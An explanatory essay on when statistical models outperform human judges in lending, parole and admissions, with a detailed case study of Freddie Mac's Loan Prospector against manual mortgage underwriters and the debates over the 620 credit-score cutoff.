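# When models beat human judges: how better accuracy turns fraud flags, prices and risk scores into decisions

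## What it means for a model to beat human judgment

Banks, insurers, landlords, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or what rent a flat will fetch. Social scientists have compared such predictions with those of trained professionals since the 1920s, and the models have usually done at least as well and often better. An institution that finds its model more accurate than its staff must then decide how much weight to give the model's output. It can let employees ignore the output, act on it automatically without an employee reviewing it first, or choose something in between.

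A model "beats" human judgment when its predictions are better than those of particular people, on a particular set of cases and by a particular measure. The result may change if the people, the cases or the measure change. Better predictions also do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because several steps lie between the two.

### From an application to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank records her income, debts, years in her present job and late payments. A model compares these entries with the records of earlier borrowers and gives her case a number, called a score, which here is an 8% probability of default. The bank can't act on the score until it sets a threshold, the score above or below which it takes a given action.

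Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that is not. Lending then breaks even at a 10% probability of default, since 0.9 × $1,000 equals 0.1 × $9,000. The bank sets its threshold at 10%, and the applicant's 8% is below it, so the software recommends approval. A loan officer reads the recommendation and makes the decision. If she refuses the loan, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

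A bank that recovers more from its defaulters, and so loses only $4,000 on each, would break even at 20%. Using the same model and scores, it would lend to people the stricter bank turns away. The threshold is the bank's policy choice and isn't part of the model's prediction. Evidence that the model predicts default better than the officers do helps show how far to trust the 8% estimate, but it has no bearing on whether 10% was the right threshold.

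### What the model has to beat

The human baseline is the measured performance of the people or existing practice that researchers compare a model with. In the cleanest design, researchers take past cases with known outcomes, hide the outcomes, give people the same information the model receives, and count how often the people and the model are right.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes one such test, in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers, from small banks in Illinois and large ones in Philadelphia, to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers used five financial ratios they had requested. On average they classified 44.4 firms correctly, or 74%. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 correctly, or 80%. Nine officers did better than that ratio, three equalled it and 31 did worse.

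The result is striking, but it is narrower than it looks. Half the firms in the set failed, a far higher share than a bank would expect among its own customers. The officers could not visit the premises or question the managers, so the six-point gap measures only how well they combined a few numbers, which is one part of a loan officer's work. Dawes gives the 80% in a footnote and does not say whether anyone chose that ratio before knowing which firms failed.

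Individual experts are only one baseline. An institution may compare the model with its current practice, meaning the mix of staff, habits and rules that produced last year's decisions. This is easy because the records exist, but last year's staff may have pursued aims other than accurate prediction. Other baselines include an older rule, such as a fixed ceiling on debt relative to income, and a random draw of cases. A fraud model that does much better than a random draw may still do worse than an experienced investigator, and readers can't tell whether it does from a press release that reports only the margin over chance.

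The choice of baseline also matters when staff and a model work together. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone, although effects varied across tasks. So even if a bank shows that its officers do better with the model than without it, they may not do better than the model alone.

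### How superiority became the normal expectation

The earliest study in this line concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s, assembled 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job before. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

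Burgess also had forecasts from two prison psychiatrists. When they thought a man was unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the point count. When they thought a man was likely to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. So the count barely beat the better psychiatrist at predicting who would not violate parole, and tied with the better one at predicting who would. However, it gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists had marked some as uncertain.

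Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, collected this and about a dozen other studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared the accuracy of specialists judging informally with that of rules based on past rates. He deliberately limited the comparison to predictions with a small set of possible outcomes, where both sides received the same fixed data. He found that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. He left open-ended questions to the specialists and, as Recht stresses, never proposed to do away with specialists.

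Dawes then showed how crude a rule could be and still beat the judges. At the University of Oregon, he compared ways of predicting how the faculty would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology, measuring success by correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of .19, though that figure rests on only 23 of the students because the committee kept changing its scale. A regression on test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college, with weights fitted to the data, reached .38. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them up reached .48.

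All of these correlations are low. A dean told Dawes that twice nothing is nothing, and Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation was better than explaining 4%. Both had a point, since the better ranking helps a university that must choose somebody, but anyone who relied on it to predict how a particular student would do would often be wrong.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled research on human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. These methods substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. In Recht's breakdown of 136 predictions, the mechanical method was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46%, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate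 in under 6%. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions and found the statistical method more accurate in 52%, the two comparable in 38%, and clinicians more accurate in 10%.

These counts justify expecting the model to do at least as well as human judges, but not much better, since near-ties were about as common as wins in the larger collection. Where the two tie, an institution has to base its case on cost, speed or even-handedness. Recht writes at one point that statistical prediction is never worse than clinical judgment, though "seldom" would fit his own figures better. Since Grove and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour, a bank or a card network still needs to test the model on its own cases.

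### Why rules tend to win

Recht's explanation starts from the way the contest keeps score. Let *p* be the prediction for a person and *y* the outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A scoring function *S(p, y)* puts a penalty on each prediction, and the contestant with the lowest average penalty over all *N* people wins:

average penalty = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Everyone with the same recorded data *x* must receive the same prediction, so one can sort people into groups by *x* and write *q* for the share of a group that defaulted. The average penalty within the group is then

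q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This expression depends only on the prediction, the penalty and the group's rate. With the Brier score, a common choice in which the penalty is (p − y)², the best prediction is the group's rate, p = q. If 8 out of 100 borrowers with identical entries defaulted, the best forecast for each of them is 8%. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that once the parties agree to judge by averages, the measure determines the best procedure, which is a statistical rule.

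By the same arithmetic, inconsistency raises the penalty. Forecasting 8% for all hundred borrowers gives an average penalty of 0.0736. If an officer's mood leads her to forecast 2% for half of them and 14% for the other half, when the two halves are equally risky, her forecasts still average 8% but her penalty rises to 0.0772. Psychologists have found this effect in real judges. Lewis Goldberg built linear models of how 29 clinical psychologists judged patients, then used each model in place of the psychologist it was based on. Of the 29 models, 26 predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they replaced.

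Dawes adds that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

A model can often predict well without the correct weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew ten thousand sets of random weights for each of several data sets, keeping only the direction of each variable's effect, and the random models did about as well on average as the models of the judges. Equal weights did better. In three of the four data sets where Dawes could make the comparison, they also beat regression weights tested on fresh cases. The exception was the largest set, with 861 psychiatric patients. Regression weights, he notes, need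 perhaps 15 or 20 observations per variable before they are worth using, and a lender with many thousands of past loans easily has enough.

No weighting can make up for a missing fact. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A person who knows about the leg lowers the forecast to near zero, while the actuarial table still gives 90%. The loan officer has the same advantage if the applicant mentions that her employer will close next month. The 8% came from borrowers with the same entries in the file, and most of their employers were not about to close.

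Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he replied that their accuracy can be tracked too. When a clinician says a case is different, somebody should record whether he turns out to be right. If he is still less accurate than the table in those cases, his colleagues should ignore the exceptions he makes. The advice is sound partly because memory is less reliable than a count. Dawes remarks that people readily recall the one acquaintance who defied a formula, and an officer who was once right about a failing employer may start to see failing employers too often.

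### Counting the mistakes

Overall accuracy can leave out most of what an institution needs to know. If a welfare agency has 1,000 claims and 20 are fraudulent, the base rate (the share of all cases that are truly positive) is 2%. A model that cleared every claim would be right 98% of the time but would never find a fraud.

Now suppose that a real model flags 50 claims and 15 of them are fraudulent. The other 35 are false positives, innocent cases that the model flagged. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. A random draw of 50 claims would contain one fraud on average, so the model finds fifteen times as many frauds as chance would, but most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. An agency can truthfully report either fact and leave out the other. High precision is even harder to maintain with card payments, where fraud is far rarer.

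Often the outcomes are missing. Suppose a bank's officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. The bank knows that 5% of its borrowers defaulted, but not how the 400 applicants it refused would have done. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that humans approved. Dawes encountered this problem in admissions, where studies of prediction can follow only the students the university accepted.

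Outcomes are missing for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between human and model. If the human accepts a loan that the model would reject, called a swap-out, the bank can see how the loan turned out. A swap-in is the reverse, and it leaves no outcome to check because the human turned the applicant down. It is therefore much harder to prove that a model could safely approve more people than that it could have avoided some bad loans, although researchers studying bail have made progress by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

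### An average and a single case

At the percentages from the bankruptcy experiment, the model would be right on 80 of 100 applications and the officer on 74. If they disagreed on 20, the model must have been right on 13 of those and the officer on 7, since only that split produces a gap of six. Someone who had to bet on each disagreement, knowing nothing else, should bet on the model, because it is nearly twice as likely to be right. She would still lose seven of the twenty bets, and she could not tell from the two averages which seven.

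The psychologist Gordon Allport went further in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill later answered this kind of objection by pointing out that if every patient were unique in that sense, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's table.

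Hill's reply defends the use of rates, but it doesn't make a rate a fact about one person. The applicant's 8% depends on which columns the bank chose to record. If the bank added a column for her employer's financial health, she would join another group with another rate, though nothing about her had changed. A procedure's average advantage applies to a population, so it gives a bank good reason to prefer that procedure when making thousands of loans, but it doesn't prove to a welfare agency that a particular claimant committed fraud.

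### Four steps of delegation

How much a wrong score matters depends on what has to happen before the score takes effect. A model's output can have one of four roles in a decision, shown here for the loan.

| Step | What the officer does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads the score with the rest of the file and decides | The application waits |
| Default | May change the recommended outcome | The recommendation takes effect |
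| Default that needs a written reason to override | May change the outcome, and must then explain why in writing | The recommendation takes effect |
| Automatic execution | Sees the file afterwards, if at all | The software approves or refuses |

The same model, with the same accuracy, can be used at any of these steps, and an institution can move from one to another without announcing it. If a manager gives officers two minutes for each file, the model's output will work much like a default even if the handbook calls it advice. Requiring a written reason makes an override more laborious, which discourages good overrides along with bad ones. It also creates the record Meehl wanted, of what people said when they called a case different and whether they were right.

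### When to follow the model

Deference means following a model's output without weighing one's own evidence about the case. *Executive Judgement* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Deference is also a behaviour, so an officer can defer to software she distrusts, approving whatever it recommends because she has forty files to clear.

Automation bias is a narrower fault, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. The officer shows this bias if he has read the letter about the closing employer and still clicks "approve". *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes over-reliance similarly, as deferring despite contradictory contextual knowledge or better judgment. If an officer has no such letter and approves at 8%, he has made no mistake, even if the borrower later defaults.

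Many people trust accurate models too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that forecasters often chose a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after watching the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Institutions do this too. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, and those that did made fewer errors.

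Across the experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were estimating something in a picture or forecasting a song's popularity. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

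The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues studied how people weigh advice by its source. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that seemed to show that patients always prefer a human. Patients did prefer the human when the two providers had equal records, but they preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. None of this supports a general rule that professionals defer to models or resist them. If anything, the experiments suggest that expert staff at a bank or a court will resist models more than the public would.

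It is rational to follow a model when it has predicted the outcome the institution cares about better than the people who would otherwise decide, on recent cases of the same kind, and when those people know nothing relevant that is missing from the data. The cases must be recent because populations change. Recht points to medical risk scores that stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years, and he warns that staff who defer for long enough lose the expertise they would need to notice the decline.

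An officer who knows something that isn't in the file can improve the results by overriding the model selectively. In the example of 100 applications, if she overrides the model every time she disagrees, accuracy falls from 80% to her own 74%. If she overrides it only five times, each time because of a hard fact from outside the file, and is right four times, accuracy rises to 83%. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides improve the results as long as more than half are right.

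Wrongly approving a loan costs the bank in the example $9,000, while wrongly refusing one costs it $1,000. Refusing loans that the model would approve therefore saves money overall if more than one in ten of those borrowers would have defaulted. Approving loans that the model would refuse makes money only if more than nine in ten of those borrowers repay. The bank can check only the approvals against its own records, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

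## Mortgage underwriting: Freddie Mac's system against manual underwriters

American lenders sell many of their home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to buy mortgages and turn them into securities for investors. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), lenders formally set their own lending standards, but in practice the two companies' purchase rules heavily shape them. In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, a program that rated the default risk of a mortgage application and showed the lender how Freddie Mac would treat the loan. Fannie Mae released a competing program, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time.

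Freddie Mac's researchers later compared the program's ratings with human underwriters' ratings of the same mortgages. Lenders had already made all of these loans, so the researchers knew how each one turned out, including those the underwriters rated poorly.

### Underwriting by hand

Underwriters judged whether an applicant had repaid earlier debts (credit), could afford this one (capacity), and was buying a house worth enough to cover it (collateral). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac added "knock-out rules", each of which capped a single measure (Duke University, 2021). One capped the loan as a share of the property's value, and another capped monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income (the debt-to-income ratio), usually at about 36%.

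Underwriters used their own judgment in marginal cases, such as a borrower with a high ratio but a spotless credit history. Mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter seldom saw enough of them to learn which strengths made up for which weaknesses, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*.

The first attempts to automate underwriting copied human experts. In the early 1990s Countrywide, a large lender, built a system based on how skilled underwriters made decisions. Its main aim was to let each employee handle more loans. These systems were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted their accuracy, because nobody had checked whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound.

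Freddie Mac's modellers used records of past loans instead. They found that borrowers with a FICO score below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. FICO is a general credit score that the firm Fair Isaac computes from credit-bureau files. The size of the down payment also predicted default well, but the debt-to-income ratio added little. Foote and colleagues explain that people tend to default when they lose income while owing more than the house is worth, and a borrower who loses her job can't make the payments whether they took 30% of her salary or 45%.

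Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page form, the Gold Measure Worksheet, which added up "risk units" and passed any loan with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues apply it to imaginary applicants. One borrows 90% of the price and has debt payments above 50.5% of income, which adds 30 units, but a FICO score over 790 subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another borrows the same share and has debt payments below 32.6% of income, but a FICO score of 640 adds 17 units, so the loan fails. The knock-out rule on income would have reversed both decisions.

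### Doubts and promises

Many people distrusted the new software. Gates, Waldron and Zorn recall in *Automated Underwriting* (2003) that people asked whether it would work and whether it would raise costs or shut out low-income borrowers. Senator Carol Moseley Braun of Illinois asked both companies for written assurances that it would be good for borrowers.

Freddie Mac replied in 1996 with what Gates and colleagues call a set of promises. It said models based on millions of mortgages could be trusted, weighing many risks at once would be more accurate than traditional underwriting, software would leave less room for discrimination, and costs would fall. The other promises depended on accuracy, because a company that owned or guaranteed the loans would have had no use for a cheap, impartial system that picked the wrong borrowers.

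Freddie Mac already had some evidence for this. The company had bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender under a programme for lower-income buyers, and its quality-control staff reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored a sample of 700 on the worksheet in a few hours and found about half fit to buy. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also approved about half, but they chose a substantially different set of loans.

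Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed, and fell 30 days behind at nine times the rate. Loans the underwriters rejected did almost exactly as well as the ones they approved. John Straka, who reported the comparison in 2000, likened the underwriters' ratings to coin flips.

### The same loans, rated twice

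Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn returned to these mortgages in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002). They used emulations of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector to rescore nearly 1,000 of the loans, all made in 1993 and 1994. They followed payments to mid-2001 and counted a loan as delinquent if it fell 90 days behind. In the table, a relative delinquency of 1 is the average for the whole sample.

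| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | 1995 version: share of loans | 1995 version: relative delinquency | 2000 version: share of loans | 2000 version: relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept (swap-in) | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution (swap-out) | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

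The underwriters' own record follows from the 1995 columns by arithmetic, weighting each cell by its share of the loans:

rated "accept" by hand: (24.0 × 0.21 + 27.5 × 1.75) ÷ 51.5 = 1.03

rated "caution" by hand: (20.8 × 0.21 + 27.7 × 1.52) ÷ 48.5 = 0.96

The loans that the underwriters approved therefore did slightly worse than the ones they questioned. (Foote and colleagues print 1.04 and 0.96, which differ from the figures here because of rounding.) The same calculation for the 1995 version of Loan Prospector gives 0.21 for the loans it rated "accept" and 1.63 for those it rated "caution", so the "caution" loans went bad almost eight times as often.

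The swap-ins are the most useful part of the table because lenders rarely learn how such cases turn out. Here the underwriters gave their "caution" after the lender had paid out the money, so the loans' outcomes could be observed. These borrowers repaid as reliably as the ones both sides approved, while the swap-outs were at least as bad as the loans both sides questioned. So once Loan Prospector had rated a loan, the underwriters' opinion added almost nothing to the forecast.

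### How far the result reaches

Gates and colleagues report delinquency only relative to the average rate, but a footnote makes it possible to estimate that average. In their type of model, a coefficient of zero means a 50% chance of delinquency, and the footnote equates this with 4.8 times the average, so the average is about 10%. On that estimate, only four or five of the roughly 200 swap-ins under the 1995 version were delinquent, compared with around 50 of about 275 swap-outs. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but the swap-ins' relative rate of 0.21 is imprecise, since two more delinquent loans would have raised it by almost half. The two "caution" cells for the 2000 version are even smaller, with fewer than 60 and fewer than 70 loans.

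If about 10% of the loans in the sample went bad, then about 17% of those that the 1995 version marked "caution" went bad. If a lender had refused every loan marked "caution", the other 83% would have been false positives. Freddie Mac asked lenders to treat "caution" as a reason for further review, and the figures support that use much better than they support automatic rejection.

How the loans were selected matters more than how many there were. The lender's own underwriters had approved all these borrowers, perhaps after meeting them or phoning their employers, and had presumably turned away the applicants who looked worst to them. The later reviewers were looking for faults that their colleagues had missed, whereas Loan Prospector had not screened the applications before. The task was therefore harder for the reviewers than for the program, and the test can't show what would have happened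 to applicants who never got a loan. There is randomised evidence on underwriting for car loans, but this test wasn't randomised.

All the loans also came from one lender and one affordable-housing programme, and quality control had already queried them. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the software and gained when lenders used it. By 2000 the company also had several years of payment records on these borrowers and could have used them to build the newer version. The 1995 version is therefore the fairer test, and it also had the wider gap between accepts and cautions.

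The study gives good reason to prefer Loan Prospector to a second manual review of files like these, but it doesn't show that the first underwriter, who dealt with the applicant, contributed nothing.

### A more generous threshold

The 1995 version accepted 45% of the loans, and the 2000 version accepted 87% of the same loans. Freddie Mac's researchers attribute the increase to a more accurate tool and growing confidence in it. However, the relative delinquency of the accepted loans rose from 0.21 to 0.70. If the newer version accepted every loan the older one did, the loans it added must have had a relative delinquency of about 1.2, worse than both the sample average and the loans the underwriters had approved by hand.

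That may have been a sensible trade-off. A lender that accepts only the safest 45% turns away many people who would have repaid, and by the estimate above, about nine in ten of the added borrowers avoided serious delinquency. But it was a decision about how much risk to take, and the original result could not show how much was right. The 1995 cautions included about 90% of the loans that later went bad, compared with about 39% for the 2000 cautions. A lender told only that the program beat human underwriters would not have known that the program was now screening out far fewer of the bad loans.

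Gates and colleagues also tested the change on a larger set, using each version of the model to score all the conventional applications that Loan Prospector received in 2002. The accept rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% under the 1995 version to 83% under the 2002 version. The rise is evidence of wider access to credit, as they argue, but these applications had no payment history yet, so the accept rates don't show how the extra loans would perform.

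The ranking itself held up in a check on loans from 1996 and 1997 that Freddie Mac bought. Among low- and moderate-income borrowers, 17.9% of the tenth scored as riskiest became seriously delinquent, compared with 0.16% of the tenth scored as safest.

### Why lenders went along

Lenders were slow to adopt the software. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) cites trade-press reports from the time in which lenders complained about fees and the cost of training and equipment. An approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender who claimed to love Loan Prospector said it was not cost-effective. In the first half of 1997, the two companies' systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans.

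Use jumped in 1998, when falling interest rates brought a wave of refinancing and lenders could not hire underwriters fast enough. It levelled off at just over 60% in 2001. The four-cell study came out in 2002, so it can't have persuaded lenders to adopt the system by then, although Freddie Mac had been promising greater accuracy since 1996. By late 2003 Loan Prospector was processing 40,000 applications a day, as many as it had processed in all of 1995. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan put the share of American mortgages underwritten on the two companies' systems at around two-thirds in 2023.

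Lenders talked about cost more than any other incentive. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reported a study by Fannie Mae, which sold an automated underwriting system, in which retail lenders saved about $1,300 a loan. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the first users of Loan Prospector closed home-purchase loans 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders and refused applicants 11.3 days sooner, a smaller gain in speed than early advertising had suggested. American Banker's *Mortgage industry's need for speed played big role in crisis*, an opinion piece, argues that lenders with near-identical products competed on service, and that this competition spread statistical models from credit checks to property appraisals.

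The most important incentive, though, was that Freddie Mac would buy a loan its own system rated "accept" without analysing it further. A competing program might predict default just as well, but its rating could not commit Freddie Mac to buying the loan. Lenders also used the two systems for loans they intended to keep, because an "accept" had become a recognised sign that a loan was sound.

The contract of sale had a similar effect. A lender that sells a mortgage warrants that the loan meets the buyer's guidelines, and the buyer can make it take back a loan that doesn't. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae waived part of this warranty for loans that their software approved. The lender no longer had to vouch for the borrower's creditworthiness but was still responsible for the accuracy of the data it entered.

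An underwriter who had doubts about a borrower whom Loan Prospector had accepted still had good reason to approve the loan. If she refused it, her employer lost the business. If she approved it and the borrower defaulted, Freddie Mac bore the loss, as long as the data were right. But if she used her own judgment to approve a loan that the system had rated "caution", her employer might have to buy it back.

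The warranty terms have changed several times since then. When house prices fell after 2006, both companies demanded that lenders buy back more faulty loans, and lenders became more careful about the rules. In September 2012 the companies began setting time limits on these demands and explaining which defects could lead to one. For loans sold from January 2013, lenders generally didn't have to buy back a loan over underwriting defects after 36 months of on-time payments, with exceptions such as fraud.

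In 2016 Fannie Mae introduced a programme called Day 1 Certainty. When lenders sell it a loan, the programme frees them from responsibility for the accuracy of any income, asset or employment information that Fannie Mae's software has confirmed from outside records. Freddie Mac offers similar terms. The waiver of the 1990s covered only the judgment of risk and left lenders responsible for these facts.

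Gates and colleagues stress that lenders never had to lend on an "accept" or refuse on a "caution". In practice, though, an "accept" meant the loan was approved by default or almost automatically, while a "caution" sent the file to a person. Some lenders ran every application through the software and had staff underwrite only those it did not accept. These lenders no longer had anyone independently rate the accepted loans, so they stopped producing evidence of whether a human could still catch something the program missed.

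### The line at 620

Freddie Mac also encouraged lenders to use credit scores when they underwrote by hand. In July 1995 its head of risk management, Michael Stamper, wrote to lenders that a basic review was enough for applicants with FICO scores above 660. Applicants between 620 and 660 needed a fuller review, and below 620 the underwriter should examine the credit history in detail and treat the score as a strong warning. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within months. The letter used the cut-offs to set how thoroughly underwriters should review each file, but many lenders came to treat 620 as a boundary between two classes of loan.

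Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig used that boundary as a natural experiment in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). They studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weaker credit) that lenders had sold to investors as securities. Loans just above the line, which were easier to sell, defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, even though a borrower who scores 621 is nearly identical to one who scores 619 and should be, if anything, slightly less risky.

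The gap appeared in loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, where any extra checking depended on the lender's own effort. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked less when they expected to sell the loan.

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders had adopted the 620 cut-off because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told them to check applicants below it more carefully. Because checking a file takes time, it may make sense to do so only for riskier applicants, whether or not the lender plans to sell the loan. In their data, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at credit-score cut-offs where the share of loans sold did not. If they are right, a jump in defaults at 620 doesn't show that selling loans made lenders careless.

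Keys, Seru and Vig had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They separated prime loans from subprime ones and found the effect in subprime loans with low documentation, where lenders could sell loans above the line more often and more quickly. On this view, pooling all types of mortgage hides the loans where the incentive affected lenders.

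Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers less above 620, but they dispute why. For the use of scores, the drop in checking matters more than the reason for it. A score of 621 gave lenders almost the same information as 619, but they checked the borrower less closely, and this affected defaults.

### When the score changes the loans behind it

A model's estimates can go wrong if lenders trust it enough to change the routine that produced the loans it was fitted to. Suppose 100 applicants have identical entries on the form. Eighty have steady jobs and default 4% of the time. The other twenty work for struggling firms and default 24% of the time, but the form doesn't ask about the employer. As long as loan officers phone the employers and turn those twenty away, the loans on record default at 4%, and a model fitted to them will predict 4%. If the lender then stops phoning because the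 model seems accurate, all 100 get loans and the default rate rises to 8% (0.8 × 4% plus 0.2 × 24%), while the model still predicts 4%.

Uday Rajan, Seru and Vig found this pattern in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using subprime mortgages made and sold between 1997 and 2006. As sales to investors grew, lenders came to base interest rates only on the characteristics they reported to those investors, and stopped using what else they knew about borrowers. Later borrowers were worse credit risks than earlier ones with the same reported characteristics.

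A default model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults in the later years. Falling house prices would also have caused such errors, but the errors were largest among borrowers for whom unrecorded information was most valuable, as expected if lenders had stopped collecting that information.

In Freddie Mac's test, the reviewers added nothing to Loan Prospector's forecast, but another underwriter had already screened the loans they reviewed. If a lender stopped using underwriters because of this result, its new loans would not go through that screening, and the result would no longer apply to them.

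The subprime evidence applies only partly to Loan Prospector. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) notes that lenders usually still underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand. The studies of the 620 credit score cutoff and of failing default models therefore concern reliance on credit scores and reported data in general, and they don't measure how Freddie Mac's program performed.

Prime lenders faced a related weakness, since the program's assessments were only as reliable as the data that staff entered. Credit Slips warned in 2006 that mortgage fraud and careless data entry were increasing. Freddie Mac let a lender resubmit an application up to 15 times for a fee of about $20. This let honest staff correct mistakes, but it could also have helped others find out which entries turned a "caution" into an "accept".

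Foote and colleagues cite a comparison of incomes on mortgage records with incomes in census surveys. In five states, the mortgage incomes were up to 30% higher in 2005 and 2006, but at most 10% higher in 2000. They caution that some of this gap may be innocent, because borrowers buying more expensive houses have to document income they could otherwise leave out.

### Larger loans and dearer houses

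The new models gave the debt-to-income ratio much less weight, so lenders began to approve loans that the old ceilings would have ruled out. In 1996, Freddie Mac's Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn publicized the case of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 house, with payments that would take nearly 45% of her income. Her application was approved in three days. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite reports of Loan Prospector accepting ratios as high as 72%, at first mostly for borrowers with strong credit, large down payments or ample savings.

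The study measures the effect by comparing the first lenders to use each company's system. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Lenders generally chose the system of the company to which they already sold their loans. Since both groups had automated, a difference between them after 1994 should therefore reflect the new rules. The study compares home-purchase loans made in the same postal area, income bracket and year, from 1992 to 1996. The comparison ends in 1996 because Desktop Underwriter adopted similar rules around 1997.

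Among Loan Prospector's users, the share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points from an average of 22%, an increase of about 10% spread across all income groups. Earlier versions of the study, titled *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, put the increase at around 30% (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) and then around 18% (2025). All these versions found an increase, but the estimate has shrunk by two-thirds in two years and should be treated as provisional.

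House prices also rose. After three years, they had risen by an extra 1.8% where the market share of early Loan Prospector users was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher. Areas with more early Desktop Underwriter users had no clear rise, which suggests that the new lending rules, not automation alone, raised prices.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend the result to the whole country and calculate that adoption of the two systems could account for 16% growth in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that this assumes later adopters had the same effect as early ones, and that local effects add up to a national one. The second assumption is doubtful if the supply of money for mortgages was limited, because extra borrowing in one place would have raised interest rates everywhere.

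Foote and colleagues argue that the looser standards of the 1990s did not cause the boom of the 2000s. They agree that lenders relaxed income requirements, but find that this mainly helped young graduates, whose pay was likely to rise, buy sooner. In the 2000s, average mortgages grew by similar proportions at all income levels, which they take as a sign that people everywhere expected house prices to keep rising.

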